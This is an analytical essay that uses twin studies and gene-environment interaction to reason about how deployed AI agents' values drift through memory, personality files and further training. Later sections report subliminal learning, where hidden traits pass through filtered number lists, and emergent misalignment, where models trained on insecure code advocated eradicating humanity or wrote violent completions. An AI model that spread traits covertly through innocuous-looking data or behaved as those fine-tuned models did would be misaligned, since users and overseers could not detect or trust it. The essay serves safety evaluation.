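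In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the agents' settings. They ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. A control agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default settings. Four agents used other models with the same settings. Another four kept Gemini but had different personality files, which told them how to behave, and the last four had different operating rules, which covered their memory and how freely they could act. The table shows the average number of words in each agent's posts and comments.

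| What varied | Shortest average | Longest average |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 92 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, the control) | 216 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Personality file | 9 ("Oracle") | 261 ("Explainer") |
| Operating rules | 66 ("Drifter") | 93 ("Ghost") |

Wilson and colleagues do not report variance shares, but we can estimate them by assuming that the effects add. With the control included in each group, the variance in length is about 2,469 between models, 6,829 between personality files and 97 between sets of rules. If a company combined every model with every set of rules, differences between models would account for 2,469 / (2,469 + 97), or 96% of the variance. If it combined every model with every personality file, they would account for 27%.

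The researchers' conclusion that personality files are the dominant influence on behaviour depends on which files they wrote and which behaviour they measured. They made the personalities as different as possible and told Oracle to speak rarely. With milder personalities, the model's share of the variance would have been higher. For the number of Moltbook communities in which an agent took part, the same calculation attributes 69% of the variance to the model when it is compared with the personality files.

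These estimates are rough, because each setting had only one agent and chance could explain some of the differences. The control's instruction also differed slightly from the one given to the agents with other models. Leaving out the control changes the two shares for length from 96% and 27% to 95% and 20%.

The assumption that the effects add is a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 124 more words per message than the control. If switching to Opus had the same effect on Oracle, Oracle's average would rise from 9 words to 133, which is hard to believe of an agent instructed to say little. Wilson and colleagues did not try this combination, and they note that detecting such interactions would require an experiment combining different personalities with different models.

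## Studies of change over time, and what neither cause explains

Most of the human studies described so far compared people at one point in their lives. Such studies can help explain why people differ in a trait, but a company whose agent has got worse needs to explain a change, which may have different causes. Suppose checkpoint A scores 95 on a value test before release, checkpoint B scores 85, and both lose 10 points in use. Differences in training explain why A scores higher than B both before and after use, but they don't explain how far either score fell, because both fell by the same amount.

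### Testing the same twins twice

Geneticists study change by testing the same twins several times. Suppose researchers give pairs of twins a personality test at 20 and again at 25, and each person's two scores correlate 0.60. This correlation measures stability. People who were more outgoing than average at 20 mostly still are at 25. To find out why, the researchers compare one twin's score at 20 with the *other* twin's score at 25. If this correlation is higher for identical twins than for fraternal twins, some of the genetic influences on personality at 20 still affect it at 25.

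The shared environment has little effect on personality in most twin studies. If we leave it out, stability has two parts:

$$r = A\,r_g + E\,r_e$$

A and E are the shares of variance due to genes and to the nonshared environment, and each is assumed to be the same at both ages. The correlation between the genetic influences at the two ages is $r_g$, and $r_e$ is the same correlation for the nonshared environment. Only genes link one identical twin's score to the other's, so if one twin's score at the first age correlates 0.40 with the other's at the second, A × $r_g$ is 0.40. With a heritability of 0.50, $r_g$ is 0.80. The environment contributes the other 0.20 of the stability, and because E is also 0.50, $r_e$ is 0.40.

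People have the same genes at 20 and at 25, but $r_g$ can still be less than 1 because it describes the effects of genes, and a gene can affect behaviour at one age and not at another.

*Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies of this kind, with 21,057 pairs of twins and other siblings aged from 1 to 86. Heritability fell from nearly 70% around birth to about 48% at age 15, and changed little after that. The genetic influences became more consistent with age. Between measurements five or six years apart, $r_g$ was about 0.55 in infancy and about 1 at age 30. These trends offset each other, so genes contributed roughly 0.36 to stability at every age. The environment's contribution rose from almost nothing in infancy to about 0.25 at age 30. The environment is therefore the main reason adults' personalities are more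 stable than children's, perhaps because adults settle into jobs and relationships.

The early fall in heritability is less certain, because parents usually describe young children while adults describe themselves. When the researchers used only self-reports, which began at age nine, the fall was small and not statistically significant, but the environment's contribution to stability still grew.

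We can use these figures to estimate how much genes have to do with change. If heritability is the same at both ages, the genetic share of the variance in change is

$$\frac{A\,(1-r_g)}{1-r}$$

For 15-year-olds, the estimates imply that genes explain roughly 0.48 × 0.21 / 0.53, or 19%, of the differences in how personality changes over the next five or six years, compared with about half of the differences in personality at 15. After 30, when $r_g$ is close to 1, genes explain almost none of the differences in change. The calculation is rough, and much of what genes don't explain is measurement error, but a trait can clearly be quite heritable even when genes have little to do with how it changes.

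### Genetic influences that appear or grow with age

The heritability of intelligence rises with age. Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and found that it increased from 41% at age 9 to 55% at 12 and 66% at 17. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, other researchers have consistently replicated this rise.

The effect of genes can grow with age in two ways. Suppose a girl's genes put her 3 points above average at age 5 and 6 points above average at age 10. The genetic differences that mattered at 5 may matter more at 10, which geneticists call amplification. Or other genetic differences, such as ones that affect learning to read, may have started to matter, which geneticists call innovation.

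Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, separated new genetic influences from the growth of existing ones by dividing the genetic variance at a later age into a part carried over from an earlier age and a new part. They used repeated tests of 11,500 pairs of twins and siblings aged 6 months to 18 years. In early childhood, new influences accounted for the rise in heritability, and old ones tended to fade. By about age 8, hardly any new influences appeared, and existing ones began to grow.

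The estimates of amplification were imprecise, but newer DNA evidence also supports it. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* describes a 2025 study by Gustavson and colleagues in which polygenic scores predicted cognitive ability better as children got older, apparently because the same genetic effects grew stronger rather than new ones appearing. Haworth and colleagues suggest in *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly* (2010), much as Byrnes did, that heritability rises because children increasingly choose and shape their own experiences as they grow.

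Political attitudes change more abruptly. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) found no genetic influence on them before adulthood. Differences between young people came from their environments, and the influence of the family home grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. But among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, the genetic influence was sizeable, and it stayed stable for the rest of adult life.

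The researchers followed the same twins through childhood and adolescence, but their adult data came from different twins, each measured once. They therefore didn't observe the same people before and after leaving home, and some of the contrast could reflect differences between generations. The home's influence may also persist, since the study of Minnesota adoptees found that parents still affected political attitudes after age 30. Still, a study of 15-year-old twins would apparently have missed a genetic influence that was easy to detect in twins ten years older.

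### What cancels when we subtract the earlier score

Repeated measurement has another consequence for models, which follows from simple algebra rather than a published experiment. Suppose a model's score before deployment is an average *m* plus a constant contribution *D* from its trained disposition. Its score after deployment also includes the average effect *X* of its experience and an interaction *I*, the extra effect of that experience on this particular checkpoint.

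$$\text{before} = m + D \qquad\qquad \text{after} = m + D + X + I$$

$$\text{change} = X + I$$

The disposition *D* cancels. If the change still depends on which checkpoint the company used, that dependence must come from *I*.

We can apply this to the invented case of two checkpoints and two jobs. The losses are the same as before, but A now starts at 95 and B at 85.

| | Before | After routine job | After hostile job |
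|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 95 | 82 | 76 |
| Checkpoint B | 85 | 84 | 78 |

The average loss is 7 points in the routine job and 13 in the hostile one, so *X* is −7 and −13. In each job, checkpoint A loses 6 points more than average and B loses 6 fewer, so *I* is −6 for A and +6 for B. The initial 10-point gap between the checkpoints is not used in calculating either term. The checkpoint's 80% share of the variance in losses is entirely interaction.

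This is consistent with the earlier observation that the effects of checkpoint and job add, which was about the difference between two jobs. Hostile users lower both checkpoints' scores by the same 6 extra points. But compared with no deployment, deployment lowers A's score by an average of 12 points more than B's. A high variance share for the checkpoint therefore means that the models differ in how they respond to use. This difference in susceptibility is also a trained disposition, even if the first test doesn't reveal it.

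The algebra depends on several assumptions:

- **The disposition contributes the same number of points to both tests.** This fails if a model conceals a value in the first test and shows it in the second, or if the company changes the test.
- **The checkpoints have the same experiences.** If A always gets the hostile users, it will lose more points than B even with no interaction.
- **Points mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.** Suppose some experience halves every model's refusal rate. A model that starts at 90% loses 45 percentage points and one that starts at 60% loses 30. This looks like an interaction in percentage points, but not if we measure proportional changes.
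- **Measurement errors average out.** A single pair of scores may differ by chance.

Genes often violate the first assumption. Puberty changes which genes are active, so genetic differences can alter a trait over time even among children with the same experiences. But a released checkpoint that nobody retrains will have the same probabilities of giving each answer a year later, if it gets the same input under the same settings. A developer could train a model to behave differently after a certain date, but the model would have to get the date from its input. The date would then be part of its experience, so the resulting change would again be an interaction.

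### Small changes and noisy tests

Measuring change requires testing twice, and each test has its own errors. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences. Suppose a value test has a reliability of 0.8, both sets of scores have a variance of 1, and scores before and after deployment correlate 0.7. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7, or 0.6. Errors contribute 0.2 from each test, or 0.4 in total, which leaves 0.2 for real change. The reliability of the difference is therefore 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

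The test looks reasonably reliable on each occasion, but two-thirds of the variance in measured change is noise. Even if two copies of a checkpoint always changed by exactly the same amount, their measured changes would correlate at only 0.33. Someone applying the twin formulas would attribute the remaining 67% of the variance to the nonshared environment, although none of it came from the copies' experiences.

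A company can measure change more reliably by running each test four times and averaging the results. The error variance on each occasion falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the reliability of the change doubles to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. This assumes that the errors differ from one run to the next, so repetition won't fix errors caused by bad questions.

Repeating tests is harder in studies of people. Christensen, Gaist and colleagues had already found a substantial genetic influence on how well elderly women functioned. In *Genetic contribution to rate of change in functional abilities among Danish twins* (2002), they studied change in twins aged 75 or more, because other researchers had suggested that the rate of decline might be even more heritable than the level of functioning. *Age trajectories of genetic variance in physical functioning* (2003) reports that detecting a heritability of change as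 large as that of level takes four rounds of testing, and that people die or drop out between rounds.

Noise can also look like a systematic decline. Suppose a company tests several checkpoints and releases the one with the best score, which is 10 points above average. If the test's reliability is 0.8, we should expect that checkpoint to score only 8 points above average on a second test, even if nobody has used it in between, because part of its advantage was luck.

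### What the nonshared environment contains

Measurement error makes up only part of the nonshared environment, so the rest still needs an explanation. In Briley and Tucker-Drob's study of personality, the nonshared environment accounted for 52% of the variance on average, and for 31% after the researchers corrected for error.

The nonshared environment has proved hard to pin down. The measured differences between siblings that Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed don't seem to account for it, and it may consist mostly of small, unsystematic events. Turkheimer calls this possibility the "gloomy prospect", according to *Heritability*, because it is bad news for anyone hoping to explain why people differ. In one of the essay's examples, identical twins have similar groups of friends, but one twin's group happens to include somebody who introduces that twin to a wonderful job and a spouse. Comparing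 how many friends people have would not reveal this.

Unsystematic causes, such as chance events, may leave people different for a long time. Briley and Tucker-Drob estimated that, after correction for error, nonshared influences on personality at age 30 correlated about 0.69 with those five or six years later. At age 60, the correlation was about 0.88. Both corrected figures are upper bounds.

Experiments with genetically identical animals show how such differences might develop. In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice*, Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure and tracked them for three months with radio tags. Some mice explored more widely than others, and these differences grew over time. The mice that explored more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

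Mice that share an enclosure can still have different experiences. One may find a good nesting place early, or avoid an area because another mouse chases it away. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed most of these differences in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They studied Amazon mollies, a species that reproduces by cloning itself, and raised some of them alone in near-identical tanks from birth. The fish still developed consistent differences in behaviour, most likely because of tiny differences at birth or chance events during development.

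Copies of an agent could diverge in much the same way. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies may write different notes about the same email. Each copy then reads its own notes before answering the next email, so a small difference can grow.

A company could delete one note and replay the rest of the history to find out whether that note mattered. But the gloomy prospect might still apply. If each copy changed because of a different accidental phrase, the company could explain every case afterwards but not predict the next one.

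### What memory does to an agent

In 2026, researchers published several measurements of how stored memories affect agents. Most compared agents with and without memories rather than following them through months of real use, but their controls show what is needed to attribute a change to memory.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's personal habits influence an agent's professional decisions. In one scenario, the agent's memory includes the fact that the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose how thoroughly to check data before a large update to a product catalogue. If it chooses a quick check, it has wrongly applied the user's reading habit to checking data.

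The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios and ran eight models on each, five times per condition. The agent had no memories in the first condition, memories of a habit such as impatience or thrift in the second, and neutral memories of similar length and format in the third. They measured the share of important settings that became worse than in the run without memories. The average was 5% to 12% with neutral memories, depending on the model, and 38% to 83% with memories of a habit. Without the neutral memories, we couldn't tell whether the content of the memories had an effect or whether any extra text would have done the same.

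These figures describe unusually bad cases. The researchers automatically revised each scenario up to four times to get the largest possible effect on GPT-5.2. The memories also often shared words with the settings. When the researchers replaced them with memories from other scenarios that had no words in common with the settings, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

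Every model read the same memories, so the experiment also illustrates the cancellation argument. The excess over neutral memories ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points across models. Each model's own behaviour without memories served as its baseline, so a constant tendency to choose poor settings can't explain this range. The models responded differently to the same memories, although the size of the differences may depend on using GPT-5.2 as the original target.

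It is less clear that the agents' values changed. An agent that picks the quick check may be trying to please an impatient user, as it would have before. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at values by studying the reasons models give. They asked four models 422 questions with no single right answer, such as how to handle a dispute at work, and sorted each step of the reasoning into categories such as preventing harm or personal feelings. They then added a fact about the user that should have made no difference, such as age, occupation or disability, and measured how much the sequence of categories changed.

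A model's reasoning varies somewhat even when it gets the same question twice, so the researchers used this variation as a baseline. They also checked that their measure responded more to meaningful additions than to meaningless ones. On one version of the measure, meaningless additions such as filler words raised the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Disclosing a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78%. Irrelevant facts about the user had an effect between these two. On another version of the measure, such facts increased the variation in all four models by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

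This is good evidence that stored facts about users affect which values a model appeals to. But the measure does not show whether the new reasons were worse, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. The effect might also disappear once the company removed the fact from memory.

### Restoring the original self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) asked whether undoing one change is enough once an agent has stored memories. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, had a file describing its character. The original file contained instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version contained instructions to be brief and decisive. While using the edited file, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to remember. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories.

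Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on five difficult tasks, such as whether to install a security update when information was missing.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The score had risen by 5 points, and restoring the file removed 1.6 of them. The other 3.4 points, or 68%, remained, so a company that checked only the file would have wrongly thought the agent was back to normal.

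The experiment can't show that the edited file caused the lasting change. The memories came from users who wanted quick, confident answers, and an agent with the original file might have become just as decisive with the same users. To find out, Tallam would have needed to send such an agent to those users and let it keep its own memories. The result also rests on only five tasks and one small model.

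In a second experiment, Tallam used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. This time the memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each answer's meaning was from the original agent's answer. After Tallam restored the original description, the answers were still on average about 80% as far from the original agent's as they had been with the edited description and the memories.

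That is weaker evidence of a lasting change, because Tallam compared the original agent's answers only with themselves, which gave a distance of exactly zero. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.196 with the edited description and memories, and 0.149 after the restoration. If two runs of the original agent also differed by about 0.15, the remaining distance would be ordinary variation and the restoration would have worked completely. Tallam acknowledged that the experiment can't separate memory's effects from a general sensitivity to changes in the input, and planned a larger one that also clears the memories.

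### Separating drift from chance with repeated runs

To avoid this problem, a company can save a snapshot of an agent, including its notes, and test it repeatedly. It has to restore the notes after each run so that the test doesn't become part of the agent's experience. The spread of the results shows how much scores vary when the agent hasn't changed.

Suppose single test runs have a variance of 16, so the average of four runs has an error variance of 4. The company sends nine copies of the original agent through the same recorded history and then tests each copy four times. If the nine averages have a variance of 13, test noise accounts for 4 of it. The other 9 comes from real divergence, in which chance events during the history left some copies with different notes and therefore different values.

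The company can measure drift separately, as the change shared by the copies. If their average score is 10 points below the original agent's, the uncertainty from the nine copies is about 1.2 points (the square root of 13/9), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company should also retest an unused copy at the end. If that copy's score has fallen too, something is wrong with the test or the software around the model.

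Researchers can also check whether differences between copies persist on new questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, ran a similar check on image classifiers, training the same network 60,000 times with different random seeds. After the longest training, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Nearly all the apparent differences in quality came from which images happened to be in the test.

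The same may not be true of agents' values. Jordan found real differences between networks when training was short or when the test images differed in kind from the training images, and agents often meet situations unlike those in their training. A company should therefore use one set of questions to identify the copies that seem to have changed most, and a new set to measure how much they changed.

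Most companies will start with a single agent that has already been in use for months. Repeated tests can establish that its values differ from those of the original checkpoint. But the change may be due to chance, such as one unlucky note the agent wrote in its first week. To find out whether other copies would have changed in the same way, the company has to give fresh copies the same history.

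## The same genotype in different environments

A company that gives fresh copies of a checkpoint the same history learns how that checkpoint responds to it, but another checkpoint might respond quite differently. Geneticists describe such differences with the norm of reaction, a curve or table that shows the trait one genotype produces in each environment. On a graph, the environments go along the bottom and the trait up the side, and each genotype has its own line.

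### Parallel, fanning and crossing lines

If the lines are parallel, the effects of genes and environment add; otherwise, there is gene-environment interaction. The invented value scores below show three possibilities for two checkpoints, each given a routine job and a hostile one.

| Lines | Checkpoint A: routine, hostile | Checkpoint B: routine, hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 82, 76 | 84, 78 |
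| Fanning | 82, 60 | 84, 78 |
| Crossing | 90, 60 | 84, 78 |

If the lines are parallel, hostile users lower each checkpoint's score by 6 points, so a company could test one checkpoint and apply the result to the other. If the lines fan out, hostile users lower A's score by 22 points and B's by only 6, so a company that tested only B would badly underestimate the risk to A. If the lines cross, A scores better in the routine job and B scores better in the hostile one, so neither has better values in general.

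Fanning can be a product of the scale. If some experience halves every model's refusal rate, the gaps between models shrink in percentage points but stay the same on a log scale. Crossing is more robust, because A will still score higher than B in one job and lower in the other on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

The shape also depends on which environments we include. In the earlier invented case, the lines for A and B were parallel across the two jobs. But if we count "no deployment" as an environment, the lines cross, because A started ahead of B and was behind it after either job.

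Lewontin (2006; first published 1974) warns in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that studies of a narrow range of environments usually underestimate the interaction between genotype and environment severely. Some traits hardly vary under the conditions a species normally meets but vary a lot outside them. A company that tests its checkpoints only on ordinary customer-service work could wrongly conclude that they all respond alike.

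### Flies, rats and mice

Lewontin points out that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise the same human genotype in several environments. They can come close with animals. In a study of fruit flies published in 1944, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky took single chromosomes from a wild population, bred larvae with two copies of the same one, and measured survival at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C.

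In Lewontin's graph of their data, a few chromosomes led to poor survival at every temperature, probably because each carried one very harmful gene. The lines for most of the other chromosomes had different slopes and often crossed, so survival at 21 °C did not reliably predict which larvae would do best at 25.5 °C. A study of only one chromosome could have found that temperature matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the chromosome.

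Rats show even more clearly how misleading it can be to study a single strain. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used rats that had been selectively bred to be good ("bright") or bad ("dull") at mazes. They raised some of each in restricted surroundings and others in cages full of objects to explore. On the learning test, bright rats from ordinary laboratory cages made about 117 errors and dull rats about 164. After an enriched upbringing, bright rats made about 111 errors and dull rats about 120. After a restricted one, both groups made about 170.

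The bright and dull rats scored very differently when raised in ordinary conditions, but the same or nearly the same when both were raised in enriched or restricted ones. Researchers who tested only bright rats would have concluded that enrichment does almost nothing and restriction does great harm, while those who tested only dull rats would have concluded that enrichment helps a great deal and restriction does almost no harm. However, the experiment was small, and the scores may also have been similar because the test was too easy for the enriched rats and too hard for the restricted ones.

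Cooper and Zubek deliberately made their environments different, whereas Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tried to make theirs identical. They tested eight strains of mice on six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time, with matching equipment and procedures. The strains differed markedly in every behaviour, but results also differed systematically between laboratories, and on some tests the size of the gap between strains depended on the laboratory. A researcher working in only one of the laboratories would have attributed the gap measured there to the strains alone.

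According to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, scientists sometimes assume without evidence that a change of laboratory changes every strain's score by the same amount. Crabbe says in the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004) that interactions between genotype and environment occur even when nobody can identify the environmental cause. AI companies could have the same problem if they compare the same checkpoints on the same questions in slightly different software.

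Still, MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe a later comparison by Wahlsten and colleagues in which many strain differences held up across laboratories and over decades. Interactions were common, but they averaged only 17% of the size of the main effects for locomotor activity and 18% for ethanol preference.

### Adoptees, social class and single genes

Researchers look for interaction in people by comparing groups with different genetic risks. Pekka Tienari and colleagues (2004) followed about 300 Finnish adoptees, roughly half of whom had a birth mother with schizophrenia or a related disorder. They rated how well each adoptive family functioned. Among adoptees at high genetic risk, 36.8% of those in troubled families developed such a disorder, compared with 5.8% of those in healthier families. Among adoptees at low risk, the figures were 5.3% and 4.8%.

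These lines diverge. Someone who studied only the low-risk adoptees would have concluded that family life has nothing to do with schizophrenia. But the result depends on a few dozen cases. A child's early symptoms can also make a family more troubled, so the family ratings may partly reflect the illness.

Other adoption studies have found little sign of interaction between genes and environment. In the French study by Capron and Duyme, children adopted into high-status homes scored about 12 IQ points higher than those adopted into low-status homes when their birth parents were high-status, and about 11 points higher when their birth parents were low-status. But the study was so small that it could easily have missed a 10-point interaction. The larger Colorado Adoption Project tested many possible interactions in young children and found few.

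Evidence on IQ and social class is inconsistent. In 2003 Turkheimer and colleagues reported that among seven-year-old American twins from poor families, the shared environment explained about 60% of the variance in IQ and genes explained almost none. Among twins from affluent families, the pattern was nearly the reverse. A natural interpretation is that poverty keeps children from developing abilities they would have shown in better conditions.

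In 2016 Elliot Tucker-Drob and Timothy Bates combined the available studies and found an interaction of this kind in the United States, but not in Western Europe or Australia. A year later, David Figlio and colleagues found no such interaction in a large sample of twins and siblings from Florida. So a difference in heritability between social classes may depend on the country, the period or the trait, and one national study can't establish a general rule.

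Claims about single genes have held up much less well. In a famous study, also from 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with one version of a gene that helps transport serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many similar claims followed. When Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed the first decade of such research in psychiatry, they found that 96% of first reports of an interaction between a gene and the environment were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were.

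In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most-studied genes for depression, in samples of up to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of them mattered, alone or in combination with the environment. Most early studies had been far too small, and journals tend to publish positive results, so chance findings were likely to get into print.

### Many small interactions

Researchers have since looked for the combined effect of interactions across the whole genome. The essay *Gene-environment interactions* reviews these studies and explains why earlier ones had failed to identify individual variants. Suppose a trait depends on 1,000 variants, which together explain 20% of its variance directly and another 2% through interaction with some environment. A study would then need about 500,000 people for a better-than-even chance of detecting a typical variant's direct effect,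 and about 5 million for the same chance of detecting its interaction with the environment.

The combined effects are easier to measure. They are usually small, but they turn up in many traits. ("Environment" here includes anything other than the direct effect of a variant, even a person's age or sex.)

- **Body mass index:** Common variants explained 21% of the variance directly, and their interactions with age explained another 8%. Interactions with smoking explained about 4%.
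- **Triglycerides, a type of blood fat:** Variants explained 21% of the variance directly and 7% through interaction with the ratio of waist to hip size.
- **Smoking and 50 traits:** Smoking interacted with genes for 21 of the traits. On average the interaction was only 6% as large as the direct genetic contribution.
- **33 traits in ten environments:** Researchers found some interaction for 27 traits, but each instance explained only 0.6% of the variance on average.

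Most of these lines seem to fan out, meaning that the same genetic differences matter in each environment but have larger effects in some, often the more harmful ones. Genetic effects on heart disease were about twice as large in smokers with low levels of omega-6 fatty acids as in non-smokers with high levels. For body mass index, however, the genetic influences in younger and older people correlated at only 0.56. Some people's genes must therefore put them above average at one age and below average at another, so their lines cross.

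The direction of an interaction can differ between traits, so it needs checking each time. In one of the DNA studies, the heritability of education was about 11% in the group with the highest socio-economic status and 21% in the lowest, whereas Turkheimer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for children's IQ. According to the essay, the genome-wide results are only correlations, because researchers did not assign people to smoke or to be rich.

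### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

AI researchers can give many models exactly the same experience, much as Crabbe and colleagues tried to do with mice. In the experiments below, that experience is further training.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student picked up the trait anyway, as long as the two shared a base model, according to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

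Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Developers train models by gradient descent, in which each step changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the error. In a toy model with two weights, adding 1 to the first weight might raise the output on an input unrelated to owls by 1, and adding 1 to the second might raise it by 2. If learning to love owls raises the teacher's first weight by 3 and its second by 1, its output on that input rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2, or 5.

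A student that starts from the teacher's original weights has a gap of 5. Gradient descent changes its two weights in proportion to 5 × 1 = 5 and 5 × 2 = 10. To check whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply each of the teacher's weight changes by the student's matching change and add the results. The sum is 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25, which is positive, so the student has moved in the teacher's direction.

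It is no coincidence that 25 is the square of the gap. Write Δ for the list of changes to a model's weights, J for the effect of each weight on the outputs, and η for the size of the step. Then, for small changes,

$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{teacher}} = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_{\text{teacher}} \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student partly towards the teacher's new trait or leaves it no further away. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that a shared starting point makes J the same for both models. If adding 1 to the second weight lowered a different student's output by 4, closing the same gap would change its weights in proportion to 5 and −20. The sum would then be 15 − 20, or −5, so this student would move away from the teacher.

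The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee later steps will keep following the teacher once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. The theorem also doesn't prove that a student with a different start can never pick up the trait.

Several experiments nevertheless suggest that transfer between different base models fails. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between models from the Qwen and OLMo families. The preference fell in four of the six combinations and never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports similar results for a skill. A Qwen model that could count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests, and training on these answers made another copy of the original Qwen model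 better at counting letters. But a Nemotron model trained on a teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning requires a shared starting point, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials with small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, separately varying the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

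| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these rates are well above chance, so a shared start isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much larger. The failures in other studies may be partly due to less training or fewer attempts, since the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability.

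Which student learns more usually depends on the teacher. If a Pythia student learns more from a Pythia teacher's numbers, and an OLMo student learns more from an OLMo teacher's, neither student is more easily influenced in general. Tang and colleagues found that this pattern can fail when the student learns from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its numbers. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the student learned more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher of its own kind.

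Transfer between checkpoints from a single model's pretraining followed a simpler pattern. Tang and colleagues explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer between Pythia checkpoints by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were. Apart from the correction, this produces a fan-shaped pattern, in which the gap between a more receptive student and a less receptive one grows with the strength of the teacher, but the more receptive student always stays ahead.

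Researchers who tested these number lists on only one student model could have been badly misled. They would have concluded that the lists are a powerful way to spread preferences if the student shared the teacher's base model, but that the lists are harmless if they had used most other students. A company therefore can't certify a dataset as safe by training one model on it, or by having people read it.

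### Harmful training data and different models

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

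In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. For a sentence about what the writer would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

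Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 3.74 points worse than the secure version. The gap was 2.38 points for GPT-4o, about 1.1 for Qwen3-235B and close to zero for the smallest models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the insecure version scored 0.97 points better. Only two of the 12 open models showed a significant effect in both training runs, and three more showed one in a single run.

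Most of these lines fan out, but the line for GPT-OSS-20B slopes the other way. A study of only one model could have concluded that insecure code is dangerous, harmless or even slightly beneficial, depending on the model. The pattern also depended on the data, since reckless medical advice caused significant misalignment in all 12 models.

Even the amount of training affects the shape. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 without becoming detectably misaligned. If the researchers had stopped there, DeepSeek-V3.1, the most susceptible open model, would have looked about as safe as the rest.

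Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, using eight open models and 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and scored each from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate after training). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on good answers instead had almost no effect on average, so the changes were mainly due to the content of the harmful answers.

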